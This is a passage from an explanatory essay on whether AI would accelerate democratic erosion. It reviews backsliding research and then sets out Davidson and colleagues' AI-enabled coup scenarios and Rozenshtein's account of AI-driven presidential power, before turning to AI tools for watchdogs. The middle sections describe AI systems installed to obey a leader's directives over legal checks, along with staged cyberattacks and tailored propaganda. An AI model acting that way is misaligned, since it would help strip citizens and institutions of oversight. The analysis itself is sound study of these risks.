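# Would AI speed up or slow down the erosion of democratic checks?

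## What democratic checks are and how they are eroded

A democratic check is an institution or group able to block, delay, expose or punish misuse of executive power. Examples include courts, legislatures, civil services, newspapers and elections. Erosion, or democratic backsliding, happens when an elected government gradually weakens these checks. It differs from a coup because the government won office in an election and most of what it does is legal, or looks legal at the time.

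Since 1990, governments in more than forty countries have eroded democratic checks in this way, usually over several years. Writers disagree about how artificial intelligence will change that pace. Some expect AI used in surveillance, propaganda and administration to let a leader do this in months. Others expect it to strengthen the journalists, investigators and opposition groups who resist. Still others think the pace depends on politics, whatever the technology. Judging between these views requires knowing what the checks do and how they usually fail.

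### How each check restrains a leader

A court can strike down a law, suspend a decision while judges hear the case, or convict an office-holder. Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro cannot run for office after convictions for abuse of power and an attempted coup, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The report is the yearly survey by V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that measures democracy in nearly every country. A legislature can reject laws, withhold money, question ministers and open inquiries, and in many countries it can remove the leader. Regional governments also restrain the central government. The *DEED ACE Codebook v7* (Democratic Erosion Consortium, 2025) has a separate category for attempts to weaken regional governments. It is a guide for researchers who catalogue attacks on democracy.

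Civil servants handle nearly every government decision, though they rarely hold a formal veto. They can ask for the legal basis of an order, work slowly, refuse, or tell an auditor. Their freedom to do this is called bureaucratic autonomy. Watchdogs (auditors, ombudsmen, reporters, civic groups) investigate and publicize what the government does, but most cannot compel anyone to do anything. Elections let voters punish a government. In 2024, voters in Mauritius removed one that had censored the media and harassed journalists.

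These checks depend on one another. Courts need officials to obey their rulings, auditors need newspapers to print their reports, and voters can punish misconduct at an election only if they have heard of it. So damage to one check weakens others that have not been attacked directly. An institution is captured when it answers to the executive it is supposed to check. Institutions can be captured one at a time, so a country may have an obedient high court and a free press for years.

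### The usual steps

Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), described how the methods of eroding democracy changed after the Cold War. Open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud became rarer, while executive aggrandizement, in which the head of government removes limits on executive power step by step, often by legal means, became more common. Van Lit and van Ham (2025), in *The would-be autocrats' toolkit*, identified 53 episodes between 1990 and 2023 in which a sitting government led the decline of a democracy, and 17 in which the decline came about another way, such as through a military coup or a popular uprising. They catalogued more than 400 separate actions from peer-reviewed case studies of 44 of the 53. Governments reinterpret or rewrite rules, fill institutions with loyalists, or set up rival bodies with the same powers. They also make opposition costly, ban it, or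 attack critics' reputations.

Many democratic checks are easier to erode with a friendly legislature. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) lists control of the legislature among the main mechanisms of erosion, since a loyal majority can rewrite the rules for every other check. An executive can also bypass a hostile legislature. A volume from the American Academy of Political and Social Science (AAPSS, 2024) distinguishes capturing the legislature from bypassing it by appealing directly to voters and from outright power grabs by the executive. In Venezuela in 1999, Hugo Chávez bypassed the sitting congress through a new constituent assembly, which took over its powers.

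Courts are an early target because they can strike down laws. Governments in Hungary and Poland lowered the retirement age for judges, which forced out court presidents and lower judges and left vacancies that the government could lawfully fill. In Belarus, officials phoned judges with the outcome they wanted, and some judges who did not comply lost their jobs. Once the judges are loyal, legal challenges to the government's next steps fail. In El Salvador, the ruling party replaced the top judges, and the president then won a second term despite a constitutional ban.

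Oversight bodies depend on appointments and budgets, and a government can often control both, so it can weaken a body without abolishing it. India's government created a department in 2014 to control the finances of a formerly independent information commission. Mexico's government used pandemic austerity in 2022 to delay appointments to an antitrust commission and other bodies. A body without money or members produces fewer of the official findings that prosecutors, opposition politicians and reporters use to build their cases.

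In the civil service, van Lit and van Ham give the example of Slovenia, where the government put loyalists on the formally neutral council that appointed bureaucrats, then changed the rules on hiring and firing so that the executive had to approve new appointments. Serbia used a cruder method in 2017, when state employees had to supply pictures proving that they had voted for the incumbent. Officials whose jobs depend on the government are less likely to refuse or report an order. They also run the licences, tax inspections and public contracts that a government can use to pressure editors and civic groups.

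Governments often put pressure on the media through money and management. New governments replaced the top managers of public broadcasters in Slovenia between 2004 and 2008 and in Croatia in 2016. Serbia exempted government advertising from new advertising rules in 2015, which gave outlets that depended on that income a reason to avoid criticizing the government. Niger jailed journalists who had reported on corruption, in one case on a charge of using false citizenship papers. When the press is subdued, fewer voters learn what has happened to the courts, and fewer have reason to object when the government then changes the election law.

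Governments that erode democratic checks tend to change election rules late in the process, and they usually do so without cancelling elections. North Macedonia's ruling party changed the electoral code in its own favour in 2011, and Venezuela loosened presidential term limits. By this stage, the judges and commissioners who would hear a complaint may owe their posts to the government.

Checks inside the state tend to fall first, then media and civil society, and finally elections, but the order varies. In Hungary, for example, Viktor Orbán ended the mandates of electoral commission members and appointed loyalists in 2010, the year his party came to power. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) found this order on average across 69 completed episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. They compared 31 indicators in pairs,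 and when one was higher than the other in more than half of the observations, they treated it as the later to fall. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), an update, found the same order in 63 episodes.

Other researchers disagree. Van Lit and van Ham cite two studies in which media and civil society were usually the first to suffer. The findings may differ partly because the studies cover different mixes of countries. Sato and colleagues also found that media and civic freedoms decline earlier where democracy has a long history, perhaps because the formal institutions there are harder to attack.

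The sequence is also a poor guide to which democracies survive. Sato and colleagues found nearly the same order in the 62 episodes that ended in democratic breakdown and the 7 that did not. Legislative oversight and the independence of the election body fell earlier in the breakdowns, but seven survivors are weak evidence for treating this as a warning sign. *Democracy in Trouble*, which pairs democracies that survived with similar ones that did not, also found tactics common to both groups, but the leaders in the surviving democracies made serious blunders. The method Sato and colleagues used discards the time between changes, so it shows the order of the steps but not their pace.

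### Which tactics are most common

V-Dem's main measure is the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 (least democratic) to 1 and draws on the judgments of country experts. It combines the quality of elections, and the freedoms of speech and association around them, with how strongly an independent legislature and judiciary, civil liberties and the rule of law limit the executive.

Nord and colleagues list 44 countries where democracy was in decline in 2025. They call this autocratization, a broader term than erosion. Sixteen of the 44 were already autocracies when the decline began, and a few, such as Burkina Faso and Niger, had military coups. For each country, they identified which indicators had dropped clearly since the decline began, by at least half a point on what is usually a four-point scale.

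Government censorship of the media had worsened in 32 of the 44 countries. Repression of civic groups had worsened in 30, up from 22 of 45 a year earlier. Election bodies had lost independence in 25, public administration had become less impartial in 21, and legislatures had become less likely to investigate the executive in 20. No measure of judicial independence is among the twenty most common declines. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that checks inside the state fall first, because the tallies show how many countries each tactic affected, not when. A government may need to pack a court only once, but it has to keep pressuring editors. The countries that started as autocracies may also have had little judicial independence left to lose.

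Single acts and daily work require different amounts of state capacity, which is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. That ability depends on staff, information, money and obedience. Lowering the retirement age of judges takes a majority, a signature and someone in the payroll office to process the change. Reading the whole press and following thousands of activists takes many people who are willing to do it and know what to look for. AI could plausibly replace many of those people, but it is harder to see what it would add to the vote on the retirement age.

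### How long erosion takes

V-Dem scores countries and also sorts them into types. One type, the electoral autocracy, holds multiparty elections but falls short on their fairness or on freedom of speech and association. The dates Nord and colleagues give for countries entering this category give a rough idea of how long erosion takes.

| Country | Government | Came to power | Electoral autocracy from | Years |
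|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Viktor Orbán, Fidesz | 2010 | 2018 | 8 |
| Mexico | Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then Claudia Sheinbaum, MORENA | 2018 | 2024 | 6 |
| Benin | Patrice Talon | 2016 | 2019 | 3 |
| Poland | Law and Justice party | 2015 | Never; lost power after the 2023 election | – |

The figures depend on which year a decline is dated from. Nord and colleagues date the start of Benin's steep decline to 2018, about a year before democracy broke down. Zambia's began in 2011 and had produced an electoral autocracy by 2013. So some declines have already been faster than the usual "several years" without AI playing any part.

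The speed of erosion can also be measured by how long a country's score takes to fall by a given amount. Orbán took more than four years to lower Hungary's score by as much as the U.S. score has recently fallen. Aleksandar Vučić took eight years in Serbia, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey took about ten.

V-Dem's line is also a poor marker of capture. Hungary had been on the wrong side of it for eight years, but voters were still able to remove Orbán, and Péter Magyar replaced him as prime minister in May 2026. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes a government working energetically, with occasional stumbles, to rebuild democracy. According to *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from the Warsaw research centre OSW, a constitutional majority and high public trust allowed the new government to move quickly.

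### What "faster" could mean

People who say that AI would speed up erosion may mean that a leader would get from first moves to capture in less time, that more countries would be affected at once, or that checks would have less time to respond to each move. These changes do not necessarily happen together.

Democracy is eroding in more countries than it was two decades ago, but the typical decline is slower and shallower than it once was. By V-Dem's count, 12 countries were in decline in 2005 and 44 in 2025, with a peak of 50 in 2021. A 2019 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, found that the median fall in the recent wave was less than half the size of those before 1994, because rulers now tend to curtail democratic institutions rather than abolish them, as they once did. Erosion is still dangerous, since 60 of the 75 democracies that went into decline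 became autocracies.

The opposition can have less time to respond to each law even when capturing democratic checks still takes years. Orbán's government reinterpreted parliamentary procedure to fast-track its bills, which left almost no time for debate and gave the opposition only days to react to a given law. Hungary still took eight years to fall below V-Dem's threshold for democracy.

Speed could also work against a leader, since a quick attack may provoke more resistance than a slow one. South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law in 2024 and failed. Haggard argues that small, incremental abuses divide and disorient an opposition, so it may not use the extra years that slow erosion allows. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* examines 105 elections since 1990 in which leaders who were eroding democracy sought another term. Leaders were more likely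 to lose when voters could plainly recognize their attacks as undemocratic, but not when they had damaged more institutions. If speed makes an attack easier to recognize, a leader who used AI to act within months might lose some of the advantage of moving quickly. But some quick attacks could be very hard to see, such as a change to the software that decides whose tax return gets audited.

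## The case that AI would compress the capture of a state from years to months

A leader who wants to escape democratic checks needs many thousands of people to carry out orders, and persuading, replacing or frightening them takes years. If AI could do their work, the leader would depend less on their cooperation and could save much of that time.

Two works set out most of the argument. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that outperforms the best human experts. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to such AI. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), by Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues that much weaker AI, including tools already in use, could give an American president far more control over the government. Both works describe ways to remove delays that now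 make an elected leader's capture of a state take years, but neither claims that it could happen in months.

### Why winning cooperation takes time

Davidson and colleagues begin by observing that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers each hold a little power because they can refuse to act. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization with a podcast on AI risks, pointed out that Vladimir Putin cannot collect Russia's taxes or hold the army's guns himself.

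In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that leaders are slowed down by having to keep a broad coalition together, which means they can rarely seize power openly. To keep supporters behind them, they need an ideology and a plausible justification for each move. Their opponents also manoeuvre against them. In Venezuela, for example, opponents briefly locked up Hugo Chávez before he returned to power.

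Officials cause delays even when they don't mean to resist. The U.S. executive branch has nearly three million civilian employees in about 400 agencies. Rozenshtein says career officials can stall an order, misread it, quietly resist it or not know what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen." Rozenshtein concludes that the real limits on presidents have always been practical rather than constitutional.

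Many of the usual steps in erosion, such as appointing loyal officials or pressuring judges, are ways of winning cooperation one institution at a time. AI might shorten this work, though not the steps that mainly need a legislative vote.

### What AI could do in place of officials

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top experts in political strategy, persuasion, public administration and other skills useful for gaining power. In April 2025, they described such AI as far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. Much of the expected gain comes from the AI's speed and the number of copies. A system that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do about 30 working days of thinking in a day. They estimate that an AI company could run millions of copies by 2030.

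They then give six reasons to expect more erosion, even if armies do not automate.

AI could speed up the capture of a state by causing turmoil. It could put many people out of work, sharpen rivalry between countries and raise divisive new questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights. Earlier research links this kind of upheaval to both coups and democratic erosion. A crisis also gives a leader an excuse to move quickly, and Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader might manufacture one, for instance by staging a cyberattack and blaming China.

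AI might also make governments depend less on taxpayers. Countries that live on oil money are often less accountable to their citizens, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Hadshar discussed the obvious counterexample, Norway, in a separate interview with 80,000 Hours. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, and perhaps also because it depends less on oil. Hadshar put oil's share of government revenue at roughly 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and she expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. But this shift would take many years, so it could weaken citizens' leverage before an attack on democratic checks without speeding up the attack.

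Cheap AI labour affects speed more directly. Governments often have legal powers that they barely use because they lack the staff. With AI, a leader could use these powers to the full, watching far more people and enforcing neglected rules against political opponents. This would require no new law, so the legislature would have nothing to vote on and the public might not notice when things changed. A government that now has enough inspectors to harass a few newspapers could harass all of them in the same week.

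Davidson and colleagues also expect leaders to replace officials with loyal AI. An official can interpret an order narrowly, refuse it or report it to the press. An AI system trained to obey the head of state might do none of these, although we would need evidence to know whether real systems would obey unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues worry most about bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems installed throughout the executive branch, with instructions to put presidential directives first and with only minimal checks on legality. In effect, one large purchase replaces thousands of separate appointments. Officials resign and the press objects, but the president goes ahead, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

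A leader with better AI than anyone else could also plan better. Davidson and colleagues say this could help the leader win elections by large margins, form useful alliances, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks while keeping each step deniable. Wiblin imagined assigning the AI equivalent of ten people to each member of Congress to work out how to win that member over. The advantage depends on denying similar AI to the opposition, since equally good advice on both sides might cancel out.

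Davidson is less sure about this part. He told AXRP that he expects AI to become skilled at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs, but a political plan takes longer to produce results, and many other things affect them. Excelling at mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI can outwit a supreme court. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described the sceptical view of AI persuasion, that people form their opinions through relationships and sources they have trusted for years. He did not rule out AI becoming vastly superhuman at strategy, but said "it's not my main line."

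The last of the six reasons is control of information. Davidson and colleagues mostly discuss this in connection with coups, which often succeed because everyone believes they already have. An elected leader could benefit in the same way, since a judge or civil servant who thinks the outcome is settled has less reason to risk a career by resisting.

The paper's "executive coup" scenario combines several of these ideas. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and gains sole access to its best systems. His party wins landslide victories with AI-designed campaigns. He uses AI to watch the population and to sue selected opponents, then carries out a cyberattack that appears to come from abroad and claims emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, and almost nobody resists. The scenario has no dates, but it includes elections, and a leader cannot bring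 those forward as easily as he can speed up a tax audit.

### What existing tools could do for a president

Rozenshtein thinks a president could get much of this power without AI that surpasses experts. He describes government use of AI as a three-stage pipeline in which agencies collect data, analyze it and act on the results.

For collection, he cites Clearview AI, a facial recognition company whose database holds more than 60 billion images and whose customers include federal and state police. For analysis, he cites FINRA, the U.S. financial industry's self-regulator, which uses algorithms to check 600 billion transactions a day. His examples of execution include the federal cybersecurity agency's automated systems, which block over a billion suspicious connection requests a year. Joining the stages would remove the waiting between them. Software could find a person who had overstayed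 a visa, match them to a file and issue an enforcement order without an official having to read anything.

Rozenshtein's most striking number comes from Project Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to analyze video. He says that 20 people with AI now do what once took 2,000. That is a hundredfold cut in staff, but it doesn't mean the work gets done a hundred times faster. The smaller staff may matter more than speed to a leader who wants to escape democratic checks, because it leaves 1,980 fewer people who could object to the work or tell a reporter about it. But the figure comes from a single military task, so it is weak evidence of how much labour AI would save in a tax office, where cases involve exceptions, appeals and complaints.

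Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the presidency. All five, he argues, fit comfortably within current American constitutional law.

The first is emergency powers. The United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force, and courts usually defer to a president who declares one. According to Rozenshtein, these powers have been limited because real emergencies were rare and came to an end. AI could let foreign adversaries attack so often that the threat never lifts. In his example, an AI-driven attack hits the power grid or the banks, and within hours the president invokes emergency laws and orders AI to monitor all network traffic. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues.

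The second is what he calls perfect enforcement. U.S. law contains thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so prosecutors and agencies have always had to choose which violations to pursue. Congress set harsh penalties assuming that officials would ignore most minor offences. If AI can detect every violation, a president could order agencies to punish every one and claim to be doing only what the law requires.

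Rozenshtein concedes that perfect enforcement might be more consistent than human judgment, and perhaps fairer. Davidson and colleagues worry instead about a leader who enforces the law only against opponents. Selective enforcement seems more useful for eroding democratic checks, since few leaders want to punish their own supporters for every minor violation. But the same system would serve both purposes, because after it finds everyone's violations, someone still has to decide which ones to act on.

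Rozenshtein's third mechanism is information dominance. The First Amendment restricts government censorship but does not limit what the government itself says or how often. AI makes it easy to write a different message for each citizen. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which a parent in Ohio, worried about safety, sees claims that the congressional investigation threatens police funding. A neighbour who cares about civil liberties sees claims that the investigators are violating due process. Officials also persuade social media companies to push news of the hearings down people's feeds. The scenario depends on such messages changing minds, and researchers have tested whether they do in persuasion experiments.

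The fourth mechanism is secrecy in national security. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" to describe the problem: AI systems are hard to explain, and secrecy rules keep outsiders from examining the ones security agencies use. Congress therefore cannot see the system and might not understand it if it could. In his example, a U.S. military AI detects an intrusion and disrupts a foreign country's military networks within three minutes. Congressional leaders learn of it later that day from CNN. But the president also learns of it only afterward, over breakfast, so this mechanism can weaken oversight without giving the leader more personal control.

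Rozenshtein considers the fifth mechanism, direct control of every agency, the most dramatic. Under the unitary executive theory, a legal doctrine increasingly popular with the Supreme Court, all executive power belongs to the president personally. In practice, he says, a president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and leaves the rest to officials. But staff could train an AI model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would check every decision against it, down to wetlands permits and the labelling of organic food. Aides would periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct the model.

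Rozenshtein's real-world precedent is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In 2025, the administration emailed federal employees to offer deferred resignation. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE sorted the replies with Llama 2, a freely available language model from Meta. DOGE then emailed employees to ask what they had accomplished that week, and used AI to judge whose work was essential. He argues that the same method could detect dissent. He was more cautious in a later conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, published by Executive Functions as *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, where he said that he did not know how far the email project got and that DOGE had been largely a shambles. The episode shows that a government was willing to screen its employees' emails with AI, but it is poor evidence that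 the method works.

### Replacing officials or steering them

Davidson and Rozenshtein disagree about how good AI has to be before a leader no longer needs officials to cooperate. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, Davidson describes a "phase shift" when AI can fully replace people in government and the armed forces. (The podcast The Cognitive Revolution republished the interview as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.) Until then, AI may make officials more productive, but the leader still needs them to do the work. On this view, even if a government automated 90% of an agency, the remaining staff could still block an order.

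Rozenshtein thinks a president could gain a lot of control without removing officials. He told Goldsmith that officials might have to clear each decision with an AI "oracle" trained on the president's preferences. This would catch officials who openly departed from the president's policy. It would be less effective against those who worked slowly or gave the oracle misleading information, so some bureaucratic autonomy would survive.

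Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's wishes well enough. He asked if it would have predicted correctly whether Donald Trump wanted a second strike on a suspected drug boat near Venezuela in September 2025. Rozenshtein granted that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with prominent decisions like this one. But he said the model only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than officials several layers down, whom the president will never meet.

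The strongest example in that conversation is routine casework, such as benefit claims, import fees and asylum applications. Rozenshtein guesses that such decisions make up 99% of the executive branch's work by volume, though not by importance. He said that an agency could already build a model to score every asylum application, and that a president could adjust it to approve almost everyone or almost no one. Without such a model, the same change would require new guidance, training and the cooperation of thousands of caseworkers.

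Goldsmith also doubted that the U.S. government was competent enough to build such systems within three to five years, the period Rozenshtein had in mind. Rozenshtein agreed that it could not do so on the scale of his thought experiment and that the change might "take a long time." He fell back on a more modest claim, that even a 10% increase in presidential power would matter a great deal because the presidency already has more power than Congress. That claim is easier to believe, but it falls well short of showing that a president could quickly capture the courts, the press and the electoral system.

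Hadshar thinks the danger depends more on further advances in AI than Rozenshtein does. She told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, she would expect a moderate concentration of power of a kind familiar from history, and would not be very worried about anything more extreme. So even people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether existing AI tools are enough to create it.

### How the mechanisms would reinforce one another

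Each mechanism has obvious weaknesses by itself. A president might declare an emergency, for instance, but agencies might be slow to act on it. Rozenshtein responds that direct control of the agencies strengthens the other mechanisms. The president could use emergency powers through every department at once and apply the same enforcement priorities everywhere. Information dominance would also help, because people cannot organize against measures they have never heard of or believe are necessary.

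Davidson describes a similar loop. He told AXRP that the most obvious use of exclusive access to powerful AI would be to get advice on placing loyal AI in important institutions. Those institutions would then have fewer people able to object to the leader's next request. A leader allied with a dominant AI company could also offer members of Congress campaign funds or new jobs in their districts, along with arguments tailored to each member.

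In *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that control over institutions, wealth or information makes the other two easier to gain. People who control a government can enrich themselves and restrict what the public learns. With more money they can buy more political influence, and a confused public is less likely to stop them.

These loops suggest the best argument for a large increase in speed, although none of the authors puts it quite this way. Sato and colleagues found that governments usually attack checks in sequence. If they do so partly because they lack the people to attack everything at once, AI could let them attack several together. A court would then have to rule on a flood of cases while the officials who should enforce its rulings were losing their jobs and the newspapers that should report them were under investigation. Each check would lose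 the help of the others when it most needed it. If governments instead follow the sequence for political reasons, such as waiting for a new majority or for public anger to fade, the extra labour from AI would make much less difference.

Hadshar gives a more general reason to worry about speed, which is that courts, elections and social norms developed over centuries to restrain people who worked at human speed and had roughly human abilities. She sees no reason to assume that they would restrain someone with a vast AI workforce. A court can take months to hear a case, and voters may wait years for an election. In *Extreme power concentration*, she suggests that elections could have little influence if change were very rapid, because so much would happen between them. As with Viktor Orbán's fast-tracked bills, checks could have less time to respond even if capture as a whole took just as long.

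Almost nobody wants power to become this concentrated, including most people who are powerful now, and Hadshar accepts that this is a serious objection. She gives two reasons why people might still fail to prevent it. Events could move too fast for them to coordinate, especially if AI systems began designing better AI systems in a rapid cycle. They might also not understand what was happening, because the world had become too complicated, because the powerful had better AI to make sense of it, or because someone was deliberately misleading them. She thinks AI could also improve public understanding, so the outcome depends partly on who has the better tools.

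### Where the figure of months comes from

The claim that AI would shorten the capture of a state from years to months appears more often as a slogan than as an estimate. One of its most direct statements is in a personal blog post, flyingpenguin's *Levitsky and Way's "Foreign Affairs" Dictatorship Analysis*. The post criticizes two political scientists for worrying about gradual capture, and says that Nazi propaganda remade Germany's view of reality in three months using radio, a technology far weaker than modern AI. This is thin support, because radio alone does not explain the pace. In early 1933, Adolf Hitler also had an emergency decree and mass arrests.

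The political scientist David Altman describes a similar speedup in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*. He imagines an AI system that drafts a ballot initiative on mass deportation, finds sympathetic voters and directs volunteers to collect signatures, doing in days what once took activists years. But his example involves citizens getting a proposal onto a ballot, where it must still win a vote, rather than an executive capturing the state. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues more broadly that automation could accelerate democratic decline that is already visible, but this claim does not include a timetable.

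Davidson and colleagues use "months" to describe the pace of technology, but they give no durations for democratic backsliding. In one scenario, a company's AI systems invent years' worth of new technology in months, and the company builds a private army of drones. Elsewhere they say that a single AI project could soon contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Their discussion of backsliding argues that AI would make erosion more likely, which is different from making it faster. Davidson's best-known number is also about likelihood. Nathan Labenz, introducing the Future of Life Institute interview on The Cognitive Revolution, reported that Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at roughly 10%, compared with perhaps 2% without AI.

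Davidson told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to see how erosion could lead to complete control of the United States very quickly. The leader would have to change the Constitution, which takes supermajorities in both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. Senators serve six-year terms, so even a hugely popular party would need several elections to replace enough of them.

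He then suggested some shortcuts. A leader could set up a rival legislature of doubtful legality and pressure the judges to accept it, as Chávez did in Venezuela. Or erosion could give the leader enough power to automate the armed forces carelessly and then stage a military coup. In the first case, the speed would come mainly from intimidating judges, which leaders have done without AI. In the second, erosion would only be the first step toward a coup.

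Davidson asked how long it would take to gain absolute power, including full control of the military. Capturing a state requires less than that. El Salvador's president, with loyal judges in place, won a prohibited second term without amending the constitution. If an American president controlled the agencies through AI and the courts were unwilling to stop it, that president might capture many checks between elections. None of these authors estimates how long that would take.

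## The case that AI strengthens watchdogs, investigators and oppositions

A leader who replaced officials with AI would face opponents who also had AI and who usually start with far fewer people. The U.S. Justice Department had 500 people reviewing the millions of pages of files it released on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026). The New York Times put about 24 journalists on the files, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*.

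If AI did the work of 500 extra readers for each side, the department's workforce would double, while the newspaper's would grow more than twentyfold. This is the simplest reason to expect cheap expertise to help critics more than governments. It assumes that both sides get the same amount of AI, which is doubtful when one has a government's budget.

### Why critics might gain more

In *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier say that people could competently do everything the AI does in their examples, but that there aren't enough people to do it. Their argument requires only existing AI, whereas Davidson and colleagues mostly have in mind AI that surpasses top experts.

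*Rewiring Democracy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes four advantages of AI over people, which Sanders explained in an interview with Big Think. AI can make decisions faster, do more tasks at the same time, do more kinds of task, and weigh more factors at once. Doing more tasks at the same time would help a reporter with a million pages to read, and doing more kinds of task would help a small party that cannot afford a lawyer, a translator and a statistician. The book also predicts that AI will help legislators write more complex laws, so that they defer less to the executive.

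In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, which should help citizens in their dealings with politicians. Today, checking a minister's claim takes time and expertise. With an AI agent, anyone could compare the claim with the evidence and with what the minister said last year. Politicians who expected this scrutiny might stop making weak claims in the first place.

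Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which those who used AI to research political questions became better informed and better at telling true information from false. But their gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search, and search engines did not stop democratic erosion from spreading to more countries over the past two decades. If AI makes a difference here, it will probably be by making checking easier, so that more people do it.

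Page's hopeful scenario also requires that the AI serve the person using it, and that competition and transparency keep AI companies from slanting its answers. He pairs it with a grim scenario based on East Germany, where the Stasi, the secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. Even that government was short of labour, and AI could make up the shortage. The argument from scarce labour therefore also supports the case that AI weakens democratic checks. Critics may still gain more in one respect, because an investigator needs only one damaging document, while a government that wants silence has to deal with every critic.

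Schneier and Sanders accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule as easily as democracy. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of their book, notes that they regularly follow a benefit with a matching harm. In another review, *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025), Eubanks objects to the book's "thorny premise" that democracy is an information system. If the problem is that a court has lost its independence, informing citizens better does not restore it. There is fairly good evidence that AI makes exposure easier, but whether exposure has consequences is a separate question.

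### Reading public records

Panagopoulou (2025) points out in *Artificial intelligence and democracy* that few people have the skills, money or time to analyze even a public database. AI can help by turning scanned government records into text, extracting names, dates and amounts, grouping records about the same event, and flagging whatever doesn't fit before a person reads the originals.

A database of California police records shows how this works in practice. In 2018, the state passed a law opening files on police shootings, serious uses of force and some kinds of misconduct. More than 40 newsrooms have together requested records from nearly 700 agencies. They received documents, recordings and videos, often with no indication of which files belonged together.

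The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) helped build the database. Its *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025) explains how the team sorted the records. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, extracted key facts from each file, and the team used these facts to group the files into cases. People supervised throughout. The models also flagged Social Security numbers, medical details and civilians' names so that the team could keep those files off the public site.

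The team then used a program to look for missing files. It compared the files that police agencies had handed over with the uses of force, deaths in custody and upheld complaints that they had reported to the state justice department. When an incident had no matching file, staff asked the agency for it. According to Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*, this method uncovered thousands of cases that agencies might not otherwise have sent. An agency could now hide a case only if it had also kept the incident from the state.

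The public site opened in August 2025 with about 1.5 million pages. It covers roughly 12,000 use-of-force cases and more than 2,000 misconduct cases, according to *Police Records Access Project*, the team's entry for the Online Journalism Awards. People have searched it more than 8 million times, and reporters have used the records for over 100 stories. One revealed that agencies had spent decades hiding misconduct through "clean record" agreements. A defence lawyer used the records to find that a sheriff's deputy had earlier taken part in a beating that led to a large settlement.

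Staff still tested the models against hand-made samples from every year and every type of agency, and read every case that the software classed as misconduct. Neither HRDAG nor Current gives an error rate. The files also leave out most complaints, because the law covers only serious injuries, deaths and certain violations that an agency itself has confirmed.

Auditing politicians involves similar work. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched *Operação Serenata de Amor*, whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results. Page uses it as an example of how AI could automate such monitoring, though some of this was already possible years before ChatGPT.

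CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, runs Digital Democracy, which collects state politicians' speeches, votes, social media posts and campaign donations. In 2025, it added AI "tip sheets" that flag oddities, such as a legislator whose change of position coincides with a large donation. According to CBS News' *Digital Democracy*, reporters working with CalMatters data analyzed more than a million votes and showed how legislators kill popular bills without anyone voting no. The National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* describes a wildfire liability bill that died in a committee whose members had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed it.

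A donation followed by a convenient vote does not prove that the money bought the vote, so CalMatters does not make the tips public. In JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, the newsroom's chief executive, Neil Chase, compares them to a reporter's notebook: "They are notes. They are not facts." Students correct the AI's transcripts and identify who is speaking, a task the AI could not do when the project began. CalMatters has trained more than 60 reporters from other newsrooms to use the system.

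All these projects need a state that still publishes its records. A leader can stop publishing them or underfund the body that enforces disclosure, as India's government was able to do once it controlled its information commission's finances.

### Sorting leaks and mass releases

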